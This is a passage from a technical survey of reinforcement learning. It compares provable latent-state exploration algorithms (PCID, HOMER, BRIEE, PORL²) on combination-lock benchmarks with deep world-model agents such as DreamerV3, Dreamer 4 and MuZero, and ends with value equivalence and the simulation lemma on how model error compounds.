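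The lock suits the theory because it has very few latent states, yet unplanned exploration fails on it. It is easy in one respect, because the best policy reaches each good state half the time. The reachability of the hardest state, η, is therefore 1/2, and the factor 1/η³ in HOMER's bound is only 8. Success on the lock isn't evidence that an algorithm would succeed when a state is much harder to reach, such as a storeroom that the robot can reach only once in 200 episodes.

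### PCID on a milder lock

Du and colleagues tested PCID on an earlier lock with three states per step and only four actions. In a good state, two of the actions keep the agent in good states and the other two make the reward unreachable. At the last step, two actions give a reward of 1 with probability one half. An agent acting at random therefore stays on a rewarding path with probability 2^−H. Each safe action leads to one particular good state, always in the deterministic variant and nine times out of ten in the stochastic one. The two good states therefore differ in which states and actions are likely to precede them, as PCID's separability assumption requires.

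The lock has two versions, which differ in their observations. In Lock-Bernoulli, three bits mark the state and another H bits are coin flips. In Lock-Gaussian, all H + 3 numbers carry Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Each run lasted 100,000 episodes and counted as a success once the average reward so far reached half the optimum. Du and colleagues reported the median of 25 runs.

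Two comparison algorithms saw the latent state directly. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and explores by sometimes acting at random, could not solve locks of 15 or more steps within the budget. An optimistic version of Q-learning, which is close to the best possible method when the agent can see the states, solved them easily. On Lock-Bernoulli, PCID, which saw only the observations, needed about five times as many episodes as the optimistic version. The number of episodes PCID needed grew roughly as H^1.05, which is slower than the theorem predicts.

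Decodability does fail in Lock-Gaussian. At a noise standard deviation of 0.3, a little under 2% of observations lie closer to the code of a wrong state than to that of the correct one, so even the best encoder makes at least one mistake in about half of all 40-step episodes. At this noise level, PCID with linear regression failed on the stochastic 40-step lock, and PCID with a small neural network already failed at 30 steps. The network version did well at the two lower noise levels. Even where it failed, it almost always reached the reward at least once, so it may have needed only more episodes to collect the reward regularly.

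### HOMER at a hundred steps

On the diabolical lock, PCID failed at every length that Misra and colleagues tried. The two good states at each step have exactly the same past, like the left and right shelves of the robot's cupboard, so PCID merges them. HOMER's exploration encoder also merges them, but this does not harm HOMER.

The experiments also compared HOMER with A2C and PPO, two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms that shift a policy network towards actions that did better than expected. Each ran with and without an exploration bonus called random network distillation (RND). RND trains one network to predict the output of a fixed random network on the observations the agent has seen. The bonus is the prediction error, which tends to be large in unfamiliar places. An algorithm counted as solving the lock if it reached half the optimal value within 10 million episodes.

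On every lock longer than three steps, plain A2C and PPO learned only to collect the small misleading reward. With the RND bonus, both solved locks of up to 25 steps, a length at which random play succeeds once in 10^25 episodes, but failed at 50 and 100 steps. HOMER solved locks of every length tested. The comparison was not entirely even, because Misra and colleagues chose the weight of the bonus on locks of at most 25 steps and kept it for the longer ones. A2C and PPO might have solved longer locks with a different weight.

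The designers know the true states, so they can check the learned encoder against them. At step 8 of the hundred-step lock, HOMER gave both good states the same label even when it took their futures into account. This was right because no experiment could have told the two states apart. They happened to share a correct action at that step, so they had the same past and future.

### BRIEE on the same lock and two variants

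Zhang and colleagues ran BRIEE on locks of 6, 12, 25, 50 and 100 steps. It solved all of them, in consistently fewer episodes than HOMER. The comparison probably understates BRIEE's lead, because BRIEE had to meet a stricter standard. They counted a lock as solved only once BRIEE's average return over 20 test episodes was 1 after each of five consecutive policy updates. They copied the results for HOMER and for PPO with RND from the earlier paper, which required only half the optimal value.

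The comparison also included LSVI-UCB, a provable algorithm that adds bonuses and plans much as BRIEE does but uses fixed features instead of learning them. With generic random features, it got no further than 12 steps.

| Algorithm | Longest lock solved | Share of the optimal value required |
|---|---|---|
| PCID | none | half |
| A2C, PPO | 3 steps | half |
| LSVI-UCB with random features | 12 steps | all |
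| A2C or PPO with RND | 25 steps | half |
| HOMER | 100 steps | half |
| BRIEE | 100 steps | all |

BRIEE was also tested on two variants with 30 steps. In the first, the agent earns 0.1 for each move into a good state and nothing for falling, so even a greedy algorithm such as PPO should be able to follow the rewards along the right path. BRIEE reached the optimal return of 3.9 with orders of magnitude fewer episodes than PPO, and about twice as fast as on the version with misleading rewards. HOMER can't benefit from such helpful rewards because it explores the whole environment before using them.

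In the second variant, an observation no longer determines the latent state. The environment uses the observation to compute a probability for each latent state, samples a latent state from those probabilities, and applies the action to it. The result is a low-rank MDP but not a block MDP, and HOMER provably fails on it. PPO with RND failed completely. BRIEE matched LSVI-UCB run with the true features, although BRIEE's theorem doesn't cover this case.

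### The bound beside the experiment

BRIEE's theorem gives a number of episodes for the hundred-step lock. With H = 100, ten actions, three latent states and a permitted error of 0.1, the bound is

H⁹ |A|¹⁴ |S|⁸ / ε⁴ = 10^18 × 10^14 × 6,561 × 10^4 ≈ 6.6 × 10^39

episodes, before constants and logarithms. The logarithm is not small either. The encoder for each step is a table of 3 by 128 weights, and if each weight has 32 bits, log|Φ| is about 8,500, which raises the figure to roughly 6 × 10^43.

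In the experiment, BRIEE needed fewer episodes than HOMER, whose runs stopped at 10 million. Even without the logarithm, the bound is therefore more than 10^32 times the number of episodes BRIEE used. Simulating the number of episodes in the bound would take about 2 × 10^26 years at a million episodes per second.

Random search needs about 10^H episodes to open a ten-action lock once. The theorem's bound is lower than this only from H = 36 onwards, so for shorter locks it does not guarantee an improvement over random search. At H = 100, the bound is far below 10^100.

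This is consistent with the theorem. The bound has to hold for every block MDP of the same size, including ones much harder than the lock, and the proof allows for the worst case at each stage. But the theorem doesn't explain why 10 million episodes were enough.

The programs also didn't use the settings that the theorems require. In BRIEE's proof, a coefficient α sets the size of the exploration bonus. For this lock, α starts at about 700, ignoring logarithms and constants, and grows each round. With the bonus capped at 2, an action would keep the maximum bonus until it appeared in the recordings more than 120,000 times under the same label. Zhang and colleagues set α to H/5, which is 20 here, so with the same cap the bonus starts to fall after about a hundred tries.

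HOMER's settings differ from its theorem in the same way. The theorem's formula requires about 5 × 10^8 transitions at each step of the lock to train the classifier that distinguishes real transitions from fake ones, again before constants and logarithms. Misra and colleagues collected 10,000 real transitions and made 10,000 fake ones from them. Strictly, no guarantee covers the successful runs, but they are evidence that the ideas behind the algorithms work on locks with far less data than the proofs require.

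### What the designers built in

The algorithms also started with much correct information. BRIEE's encoder has three outputs, one for each latent state. HOMER's exploration encoder has two labels, enough to separate good states from bad ones. Its second encoder, which describes what happens next, has three. In the main PCID experiments, the clustering step started from three clusters.

A user may not need to know the exact number. When Du and colleagues varied it on a 20-step lock, PCID failed if the number was too small but still worked well if it was too large. The same was true of the number of episodes per step, so generous upper limits on both could be enough, at least on this lock.

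The algorithms get a bigger advantage from the form of the encoder. HOMER and BRIEE both searched over linear encoders, and the people who chose those encoders also generated the observations with a linear map, so realizability held apart from the slight noise. Nobody can arrange such a match for images from a camera in a building. All three algorithms are also given the current time step and learn a separate encoder for each step.

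The designers tuned their algorithms' settings on the same locks they used for testing. For PCID, Du and colleagues tried ten batch sizes on each lock and plotted the best. The results exclude the episodes used to try the other nine, which a robot in a real building would also have had to run.

Most of the steps that give each algorithm its character did survive in the code:

| Algorithm | Steps the code keeps | Steps the code changes |
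|---|---|---|
| PCID | Predicts the previous state and action from the new observation; builds the policy cover step by step; plans in the learned model | Uses k-means, a standard clustering method, in place of the clustering in the proof; reuses one batch of data where the proof collects fresh batches |
| HOMER | Trains a classifier with a bottleneck on real and fake transitions; rewards itself for reaching each label | Makes fakes by reshuffling recorded transitions; first tries to extend policies it already has |
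| BRIEE | Searches for functions the encoder can't predict and subtracts the unavoidable noise; adds count-based bonuses; plans backwards | Takes a fixed number of gradient steps in both searches; pools two kinds of data that the proof keeps apart when it computes bonuses |

HOMER's change matters most for what the lock can test. The proved algorithm builds every policy from scratch, working backwards from its last action. To save work, the code first adds one action to a policy from the previous step and checks whether the result reaches its target almost every time. This shortcut should work throughout the lock, because one more correct action always extends a good path, so the lock barely tests the backward construction.

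### A lock that hides its state

In BRIEE's blurred variant, the agent could still act on the current observation alone. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning with Tractable Planning in Low-Rank POMDP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a lock in which the agent also needs the history. It again has two good states and one bad state per step. At odd steps, each state has its own observations. At even steps, one good state has its own observations, but the other looks exactly like the bad state.

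The agent can tell which state an ambiguous observation came from by remembering one earlier step. If it was in a good state at the odd step and took the correct action, the observation must come from the good state; otherwise it comes from the bad one. Without that memory, an encoder like BRIEE's has the same problem as with two rooms that look identical. The agent can still choose its action easily, because the action that is correct in the good state loses nothing in the bad one.

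Guo and colleagues designed their algorithm, PORL², for such cases and used this lock to compare it with BRIEE. PORL² encodes the last L observations together with the actions between them, fits a full model by maximum likelihood, and then adds bonuses and plans backwards. Its bound is on the order of

H⁵ |A|^(2L) d⁴ log(d|F|/δ) / ε²

where d is the rank of the latent transitions and F is the class of candidate models. Memory is expensive in this bound. With ten actions, each further step of memory multiplies it by 100, because the agent has to take random actions over the whole window when it collects data. The delivery robot may need to remember a door it passed twelve steps ago, and a window that long would contribute a factor of at least 10^24.

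### Beyond locks

Parts of the provable algorithms have been tested on more realistic tasks. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) introduced AC-State, which learns its encoder much as MusIK does, by predicting the agent's action from the current picture and a later one. A bottleneck pushes the encoder to discard whatever doesn't help with that prediction. Unlike MusIK, AC-State doesn't construct a policy cover step by step. It located a robot arm in camera images despite changing light and a changing background, explored a maze that contained other agents, and navigated in a simulator of real houses.

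Song and colleagues found that the training objective behind CRIEE compared favourably with earlier objectives in a standard evaluation for systems with continuous latent states.

Another approach learns the encoder from video before the agent acts. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) proves that predicting later frames can recover the latent state if the noise is independent from one frame to the next. It also proves that if the background has movements of its own, such as passing cars, learning from video without action labels can take exponentially more data than learning with them. Experiments in two visual environments agreed with both results. The method learns an encoder but does not explore, so it depends on the exploration done by whoever recorded the video.

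Spectral methods start from the low-rank structure of the transitions. In *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021), Ren and colleagues showed that if the noise in a system has a known form, such as Gaussian, a formula gives suitable features directly from a model of the dynamics. Their algorithm outperformed leading methods on several standard control benchmarks. Those benchmarks supply positions and velocities directly, so they test planning and exploration with learned features but not the step from images to latent states.

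## How Dreamer and MuZero learn a latent world model

Dreamer and MuZero learn from images in environments much richer than a combination lock. They represent each latent state as a long list of numbers instead of picking it from a short list of states, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers should mean. Dreamer's latent state must contain enough information to reconstruct the image, while MuZero's only has to support predictions of rewards, values and good moves.

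### Dreamer's latent state

DreamerV3, the 2023 version of Dreamer, has a world model, a critic that estimates future reward, and an actor that chooses actions. All three train on the agent's recorded experience while it collects more.

The latent state has a deterministic part, h_t, and a random part, z_t. The deterministic part is the memory, which a recurrent network updates from the previous latent state and action:

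h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The random part covers what the memory alone can't settle. Dreamer computes a version of it before seeing the current image x_t and another afterwards:

predicted state: ẑ_t ~ p( · | h_t )

inferred state: z_t ~ q( · | h_t, x_t )

Each z_t is a sample from a row of categorical distributions, like a throw of many loaded dice. Suppose the delivery robot turns a corner towards a door it hasn't seen yet. Its memory h_t records that it has turned, p gives probabilities for an open and a shut door, and q uses the image, once it arrives, to determine which it is. Further networks use h_t and z_t to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image. The network that predicts the image is called the image decoder.

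Because p needs no image, the model can predict future states without new observations. It samples a state from p, uses that state and an action to update the memory, and samples again. The memory also lets Dreamer assign different latent states to two rooms that look identical, which a block MDP does not allow.

### The loss terms

The world model minimises a sum of three terms, averaged over recorded sequences:

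L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

The first term measures how well the latent state accounts for the recording. It is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual image, reward and continuation flag c_t, which is 0 if the episode ends and 1 otherwise:

L_pred = − ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

The other two compare the predicted state with the inferred one:

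L_dyn = max( 1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ] )

L_rep = max( 1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ] )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the image changes the model's probabilities, in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). If the model gave an open door a probability of 0.1 before seeing the image and 0.99 after, the divergence is 2.2 nats. If the probability had started at 0.5, the divergence would be 0.64 nats.

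The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the marked distribution as fixed. L_dyn therefore improves the prediction, while L_rep changes the encoder so that its states are easier to predict. L_rep has a tenth of the weight of L_dyn, so training mostly adapts the predictions to the encoder.

An encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same latent state. The reconstruction term counteracts this, because the decoder could not reconstruct different images from the same state. The floor of 1 nat also helps, because neither comparison contributes a gradient below it, so training concentrates on L_pred.

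Hafner and colleagues tested which signals matter by preventing some of them from shaping the latent state. On a set of 14 tasks, performance depended mainly on reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards and values. An image supplies thousands of numbers to learn from at every step, even when the reward is zero for minutes. But to reconstruct the image, the latent state must also describe things that don't matter to the task, such as the lamp in the robot's building.

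### Training on imagined rollouts

The actor and critic learn from imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from a latent state taken from recorded experience. At each of about 15 steps, the actor picks an action and the world model predicts the next latent state and reward. These steps all happen in latent space, so the model doesn't need to generate images.

Fifteen steps are too few to show most consequences, so the critic estimates the reward that lies beyond them. Its training target combines both sources:

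R_t = r_t + γ c_t ( (1 − λ) v + λ R_{t+1} )

Here v is the critic's estimate of the return, γ = 0.997 discounts later rewards, and λ = 0.95 determines how much the target relies on the rest of the rollout. At the end of the rollout, v replaces the rewards that would have followed. The critic learns to predict R_t, and the actor makes an action more probable if its R_t exceeded the critic's estimate and less probable if it fell short.

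A small bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the choice of action, keeps the actor trying alternatives. This bonus is Dreamer's only deliberate exploration, and unlike BRIEE's bonuses, it does not depend on which situations the recordings already contain. When the agent acts in the real environment, it samples actions from the actor without further planning.

The agent then adds the new experience to its recordings, which corrects the model in the states the actor steers toward. If imagined rollouts overestimate the return from a route, the actor tries it, and the recordings then include what actually happened.

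### What DreamerV3 achieved

DreamerV3 used one configuration on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, robot control and three-dimensional mazes. Rewards in these tasks differ by orders of magnitude, so researchers normally have to retune an algorithm for each one. To avoid this, DreamerV3 predicts rewards and values on an exponentially spaced scale and rescales large returns before training the actor. It outperformed MuZero on Atari after 200 million frames per game, using a fraction of the computation. Each agent trained on a single graphics processor.

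Dreamer's best-known result is in Minecraft, a video game in which every episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, the player must collect wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues gave the agent no recordings of human play but rewarded it for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond. In all ten training runs, the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, while three other algorithms with the same rewards found none.

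Finding one diamond is a modest standard, however. DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. The task was also easier than the ordinary game. The agent received a list of its possessions as well as a 64 by 64 image. It could craft items with single commands and break blocks without holding a key down for long.

### Dreamer 4: a video model in place of the recurrent network

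Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) attempt a harder version of the task in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, receives 360 by 640 images, controls an ordinary mouse and keyboard, and learns only from recorded human play. In a November 2025 interview on the reinforcement-learning podcast TalkRL, Hafner explained the reliance on recordings with the example of a half-trained humanoid robot, which is impractical to collect experience with because it would fall over and break itself.

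The new world model has two parts. One is a tokenizer, which combines an encoder with an image decoder. It turns the roughly 690,000 colour values in each frame into 8,192 numbers, arranged as 256 tokens of 32 numbers each. During training, the tokenizer has to reconstruct whole images after a random share of each, up to 90%, has been hidden.

The second part is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that predicts the next frame's tokens from earlier tokens and actions. It uses the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play, directly and has no access to anything older, whereas DreamerV3 compresses the past into one running memory.

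Like many image generators, it works by removing noise. In training, each frame's clean tokens z₁ are mixed with random noise z₀:

z_τ = (1 − τ) z₀ + τ z₁

The signal level τ ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean) and differs between frames in a sequence. The network takes the noisy tokens, the actions and the signal levels as input and predicts the clean tokens. To generate a frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in small steps, typically 64 or more, which is too slow for training an agent.

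"Shortcut forcing" reduces the number of denoising steps to four. The network also receives the step size as input. For the smallest step size, it learns from the true clean tokens, and for every larger size, it learns to reach in one step the point it would reach in two steps of half the size. Hafner and colleagues also train the network to predict the clean tokens instead of the direction towards them, because small errors in the direction built up over long videos.

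They measured the effect of each change using a standard distance between generated and real video, where lower is better. A basic model scored 306 with 64 steps and 875 with four. Shortcut training lowered the four-step score to 329. Further changes to the loss and the network, together with more tokens per frame, lowered it to 57, and the model generated 21 frames per second on one processor. According to Hafner on TalkRL, Dreamer 4 is still about 40 times slower than DreamerV3's recurrent model, which remains the sensible choice for simpler tasks.

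### Learning to find diamonds from recordings

Dreamer 4 has two billion parameters, 400 million in the tokenizer and 1.6 billion in the transformer. It learns from 2,541 hours of Minecraft that contractors played for an earlier OpenAI project. The recordings include mouse and keyboard actions and a log of events such as "mined iron ore". Hafner and colleagues used the event log to construct rewards for 20 tasks.

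Training has three phases. First, the world model learns to predict the videos. Then it acquires additional outputs that imitate the players' actions and predict the reward for the agent's given task. In the third phase, the world model stays fixed, and the policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts that start from recorded situations. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy, because the agent never tries out its policy in the real game, and a policy far from human play would rely on the model where there are few recordings.

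During the test, the agent follows a fixed list of instructions from one task to the next. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 episodes, each an hour long, in which each agent obtained a given item. VPT is OpenAI's earlier imitation agent, trained on about 270,000 hours of web video. The Gemma agent is Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, further trained to imitate the contractors.

| Item | VPT | Gemma 3 agent | Dreamer 4 before imagined rollouts | Dreamer 4 |
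|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
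| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Imagined rollouts made little difference to success rates for the early items but raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%. The diamond result is based on seven successes in 1,000 episodes, or about one in 40 of the episodes that produced an iron pickaxe.

Hafner and colleagues also let a person play inside the world model. The player could complete 14 of 16 chosen tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model. That earlier model tended to add large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4 sometimes changes items in the inventory, and whatever left the screen more than 9.6 seconds ago may come back different.

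Most of the video didn't need action labels. With labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model achieved 85% of the possible gain in accuracy on one measure of image similarity and all of it on another. Even a few labels help the model separate what the player does from what happens anyway, which fits the theoretical result that learning from video alone can work very poorly when the background moves by itself.

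### MuZero's three functions

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which has no image decoder. It consists of three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The first function, h, is the encoder. The second, g, predicts the reward and the next latent state from the current latent state and a possible action. The third, f, returns a policy p^k, which gives promising actions higher probability, and an estimate v^k of future reward. The superscript k counts imagined steps. By applying g repeatedly, MuZero can plan several moves ahead without being given the rules of the game.

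To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of imagined futures from s⁰. Each simulation follows a path through the tree, preferring actions to which f assigns high probability, that have led to high values so far, or that the search has rarely tried. At the end of the path, g computes a new latent state, and f estimates its value, which is used to update the average values along the path. If 50 simulations try "left" 40 times and "right" 10 times at the root, MuZero plays left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2.

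These counts resemble BRIEE's, but they record imagined moves within a search, so they don't send the agent to unfamiliar parts of the real environment.

In training, MuZero takes a recorded sequence, encodes its start and applies g to the actions that the agent really took, for five steps. The loss adds up the errors in three predictions at each step:

L = Σ_k [ ℓ_r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + ℓ_v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + ℓ_p(π_{t+k}, p^k) ] + c ‖θ‖²

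The targets are the observed reward u, the return z and the search's move probabilities π. In board games z is the final result, while in Atari it is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that. The last term discourages large weights θ. Because f learns to imitate the search, and the search uses f, each improves the other. Below, "MuZero loss" means only the reward and value terms, which train a model to predict future rewards and values along the actions taken in the data.

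This loss doesn't require the latent state to describe the world. If the lamp in the robot's building never affects a delivery, MuZero can leave it out. It can also give two rooms the same latent state if the same actions lead to the same rewards from both.

MuZero matched its predecessor, AlphaZero, at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although only AlphaZero was given the rules. Both play far better than any human. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's after 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play at normal speed. A version that reuses recordings of earlier play reached 731% with 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play.

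In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time increased from the 0.1 seconds per move used in training to ten seconds, just as AlphaZero did with the true rules. In Atari, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this may be because the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe precisely what such a model has to get right. Planning methods repeatedly compute a Bellman update. Given any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update for policy π is

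T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

where π chooses the action a and the environment produces the next state s′. A learned model gives its own version of the update, T̃_π. It is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

Suppose driving forward takes the robot to room two or room three with equal probability, and v is 0.8 for room two and 0.4 for room three. A model might wrongly predict that the robot always reaches room four, where v is 0.6. The average v is 0.6 under both the environment and the model, so the model is equivalent for this v. But if V also includes the function "1 in room two, otherwise 0", the environment gives an average of 0.5 and the model gives 0, so the model is no longer equivalent. The first case also shows how MuZero's g, which returns a single next state,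 can sometimes stand in for an environment with random outcomes.

The more policies and functions the sets contain, the fewer models qualify. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the rewards are known, k linearly independent functions and m suitably different policies leave at most

|S| ( |S||A| − mk )

degrees of freedom in the transition probabilities. For the robot, with 40 states and four actions, the transition rule has 6,240 free numbers. Four policies and ten functions leave up to 4,800 of them undetermined. With four policies and 40 functions, only the true model remains.

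BRIEE's search for the worst function f tests the encoder against a wide class of functions of the next picture, whereas MuZero tests its model against the rewards and values that arise in its own training. MuZero therefore needs to learn less, but what it learns has fewer other uses. For example, if collisions don't affect the reward, a model that correctly predicts the value of every delivery route may be useless for predicting whether the robot will hit someone.

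Grimm and colleagues argue for value equivalence because networks have limited capacity. They prove that the maximum-likelihood model, which fits the observed transitions best, may not be value equivalent even when another candidate model is. For instance, a small network might use its capacity on reflections in the floor and blur the door. DreamerV3's results instead support reconstructing images, which was its most useful training signal. Both findings can hold, since ignoring irrelevant detail saves capacity, while images may be the only source of frequent feedback when rewards are rare. The theorem also concerns exact equivalence, and doesn't show that training on sampled rewards and values will find a value-equivalent model.

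### Genie 4 and general world simulators

Outside reinforcement learning, researchers increasingly use "world model" to mean any general-purpose simulator (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026). One example is Genie 4, which Google DeepMind released on 27 October 2026, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026). Genie 4 generates a scene with sound from a text description or an image. The user can then move through the scene and change it with further instructions, while Google's Gemini models plan how events should unfold.

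Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* reports that objects and visual details can drift, especially in long sessions, and that interactions among several independent agents remain difficult to model. It limits continuous interaction to around a minute. The Verge reported up to two minutes, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026).

A minute would be long enough for imagined rollouts, since it is 1,200 steps at Minecraft's 20 steps per second and DreamerV3 imagines only 15. Drift is a more serious problem than the time limit, because an agent can't learn to return to a parcel that has turned into something else. An agent would also need a reward, which a simulator of scenes doesn't provide by itself. Google DeepMind presents training agents in these worlds as a future application and describes early experiments in which a Gemini model plans a robot's task and Genie 4 simulates it.

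### The three designs compared

| | BRIEE | Dreamer | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent state | One of a few labels, from the current picture | DreamerV3: a memory plus a random part; Dreamer 4: tokens for recent frames | A list of numbers, from past observations |
| Training loss | Predict the hardest functions of the next picture, minus unavoidable noise | Reconstruct images; predict latent states and rewards | Predict rewards, values and the search's choices |
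| Exploration | Bonuses for rarely tried pairs of label and action | DreamerV3: random variation in actions; Dreamer 4: none, uses human recordings | Random variation in moves |
| Planning | Backwards from the last step, by regression | Trains a policy on imagined rollouts | Searches a tree before each move |
| Assumptions | Decodability, few latent states, a realizable encoder class, solvable training problems | No formal list | No formal list; g allows only one outcome per action |
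| What is proved | A near-optimal policy after polynomially many episodes | No comparable guarantee | No comparable guarantee; value equivalence describes which models would suffice |

### Why the deep methods succeed without proofs

The tasks Dreamer and MuZero succeed at are probably much easier than the worst cases the theorems cover, even though the tasks look harder.

For one thing, their rewards are informative. In a ten-action lock with 12 steps and a reward only at the end, random play needs about 10^12 attempts to succeed once. If every correct step earned a reward, an agent could find the correct actions one at a time in about 120 attempts. The rewards for Minecraft's 12 milestones give similar guidance. They also compensate for DreamerV3's discounting of distant rewards. With γ = 0.997, a diamond 24,000 steps away has a weight of about 5 × 10^−32 at the start of the episode, so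 a reward for the diamond alone would have almost no influence on the first decisions. In Go, MuZero plays against itself, so its games produce wins and losses to learn from even when both sides play badly.

Dreamer 4 has the advantage of data from human contractors who had already explored the game. Some of them had mined diamonds, so the agent never had to discover by chance that diamonds exist or which tools are needed to mine them.

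Many of these environments also let an agent recover from mistakes. A Minecraft player who digs in the wrong direction can turn round, unlike an agent in a combination lock, and has thousands of steps in which to do so.

If this explanation is right, the deep methods should do badly where rewards are rare and random actions rarely reach them. Some of the Atari scores in Hafner and colleagues' paper are consistent with this. In Pitfall, a game of avoiding hazards and finding hidden treasure, a human player scores 6,464 points, random play scores −229, and MuZero and DreamerV3 both score 0. Both had apparently learned to avoid losing points but not to find treasure, much as PPO converged on the small misleading reward in the combination lock. In Private Eye, the human player scores 69,571, DreamerV3 26,432 and MuZero 100.

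Easy tasks explain only part of these results. None of the three algorithms that DreamerV3 outperformed in Minecraft obtained a diamond, although they had the same milestones and the same forgiving world. The imitation agents in the Dreamer 4 experiments didn't obtain one either, although they had the contractors' recordings.

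## Whether a low training loss means a correct model

MuZero searches ahead in its learned model before each move, and Dreamer trains its policy on rollouts generated by its learned model, so both depend on the model predicting rewards correctly. Whether a low training loss implies accurate predictions of total reward depends on what the loss measures and how random the environment is.

### The simulation lemma

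A result called the simulation lemma connects errors at single steps to errors in total reward. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work on exploration from 2002. Let P̂ be the model's transition rule, P the real one, and J_M(π) the return that the model predicts for policy π. If the model has the rewards right, then

J_M(π) − J(π) = Σ_h E^π [ Σ_{x′} ( P̂(x′ | x_h, a_h) − P(x′ | x_h, a_h) ) V̂_{h+1}(x′) ]

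where V̂ is the value of π inside the model. To see why, imagine an episode that runs in the real building for h steps and then continues inside the model. Moving the switch one step later replaces a single imagined transition with a real one. Moving it all the way from the start of the episode to the end makes H such replacements, and each contributes one term to the sum.

Each term is at most the total variation distance between the predicted and the real transition, times the largest difference between two values in the model. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, values differ by at most 1, and a one-step error of ε gives a value error of at most Hε. If the robot can receive a reward of up to 1 at every step, values can be as large as H, and the bound grows to H²ε. The expectation is over the places π visits in the real environment, so the one-step error has to be small there.

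When an algorithm discounts later rewards by γ, the quantity 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon. For DreamerV3's γ of 0.997 it is 333. Suppose rewards are at most 1 per step and the model has a one-step error of 0.01. The original lemma then bounds the value error by 1,108, which is useless because no return can exceed 333. The original proof adds another 1% of error at every step, so after 200 steps it has counted 200%. In fact, the share of probability on which model and reality still agree after t steps is at least 0.99^t, which never drops below zero. Lobel and Parr use this to prove the best possible bound,

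1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which is 256 here. One of their examples reaches it exactly. A robot earns 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. The true return is 333 and the model predicts 77, although it is 99% right about each step.

Practitioners often complain that errors compound badly when an agent plans with a learned model. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, finds this hard to reconcile with the lemma. Under the lemma, the error grows in proportion to the horizon, apart from its dependence on the size of the values. This is the best possible rate in general, and popular model-free methods often do worse. Jiang suspects that the problem is the one-step error, because the losses practitioners minimise don't measure it as the lemma requires.

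### Squared error and smoothness

Total variation distance is hard to minimise directly, so theorists assume maximum-likelihood training, where the loss is −ln P̂(x′ | x, a) for each recorded transition. On average, this loss equals the entropy of the real transitions (their unavoidable randomness) plus the KL divergence from the real transitions to the model's. The entropy is the same for every candidate model, so the candidate with the lowest average loss also has the lowest divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). For example, a divergence of 0.0002 nats guarantees a distance of at most 0.01.

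Deep learning models often predict a single next picture and are trained to minimize its squared distance from the real one. If the prediction is wrong by one shade in one pixel, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, so the lemma's bound guarantees nothing. The squared error can be low even when the model gets the important part of the picture wrong. In a 64 by 64 image, making every pixel one shade too bright gives a squared error of 4,096. Getting each pixel of a four-pixel door latch wrong by 32 shades gives the same error, but may hide whether the door is open.

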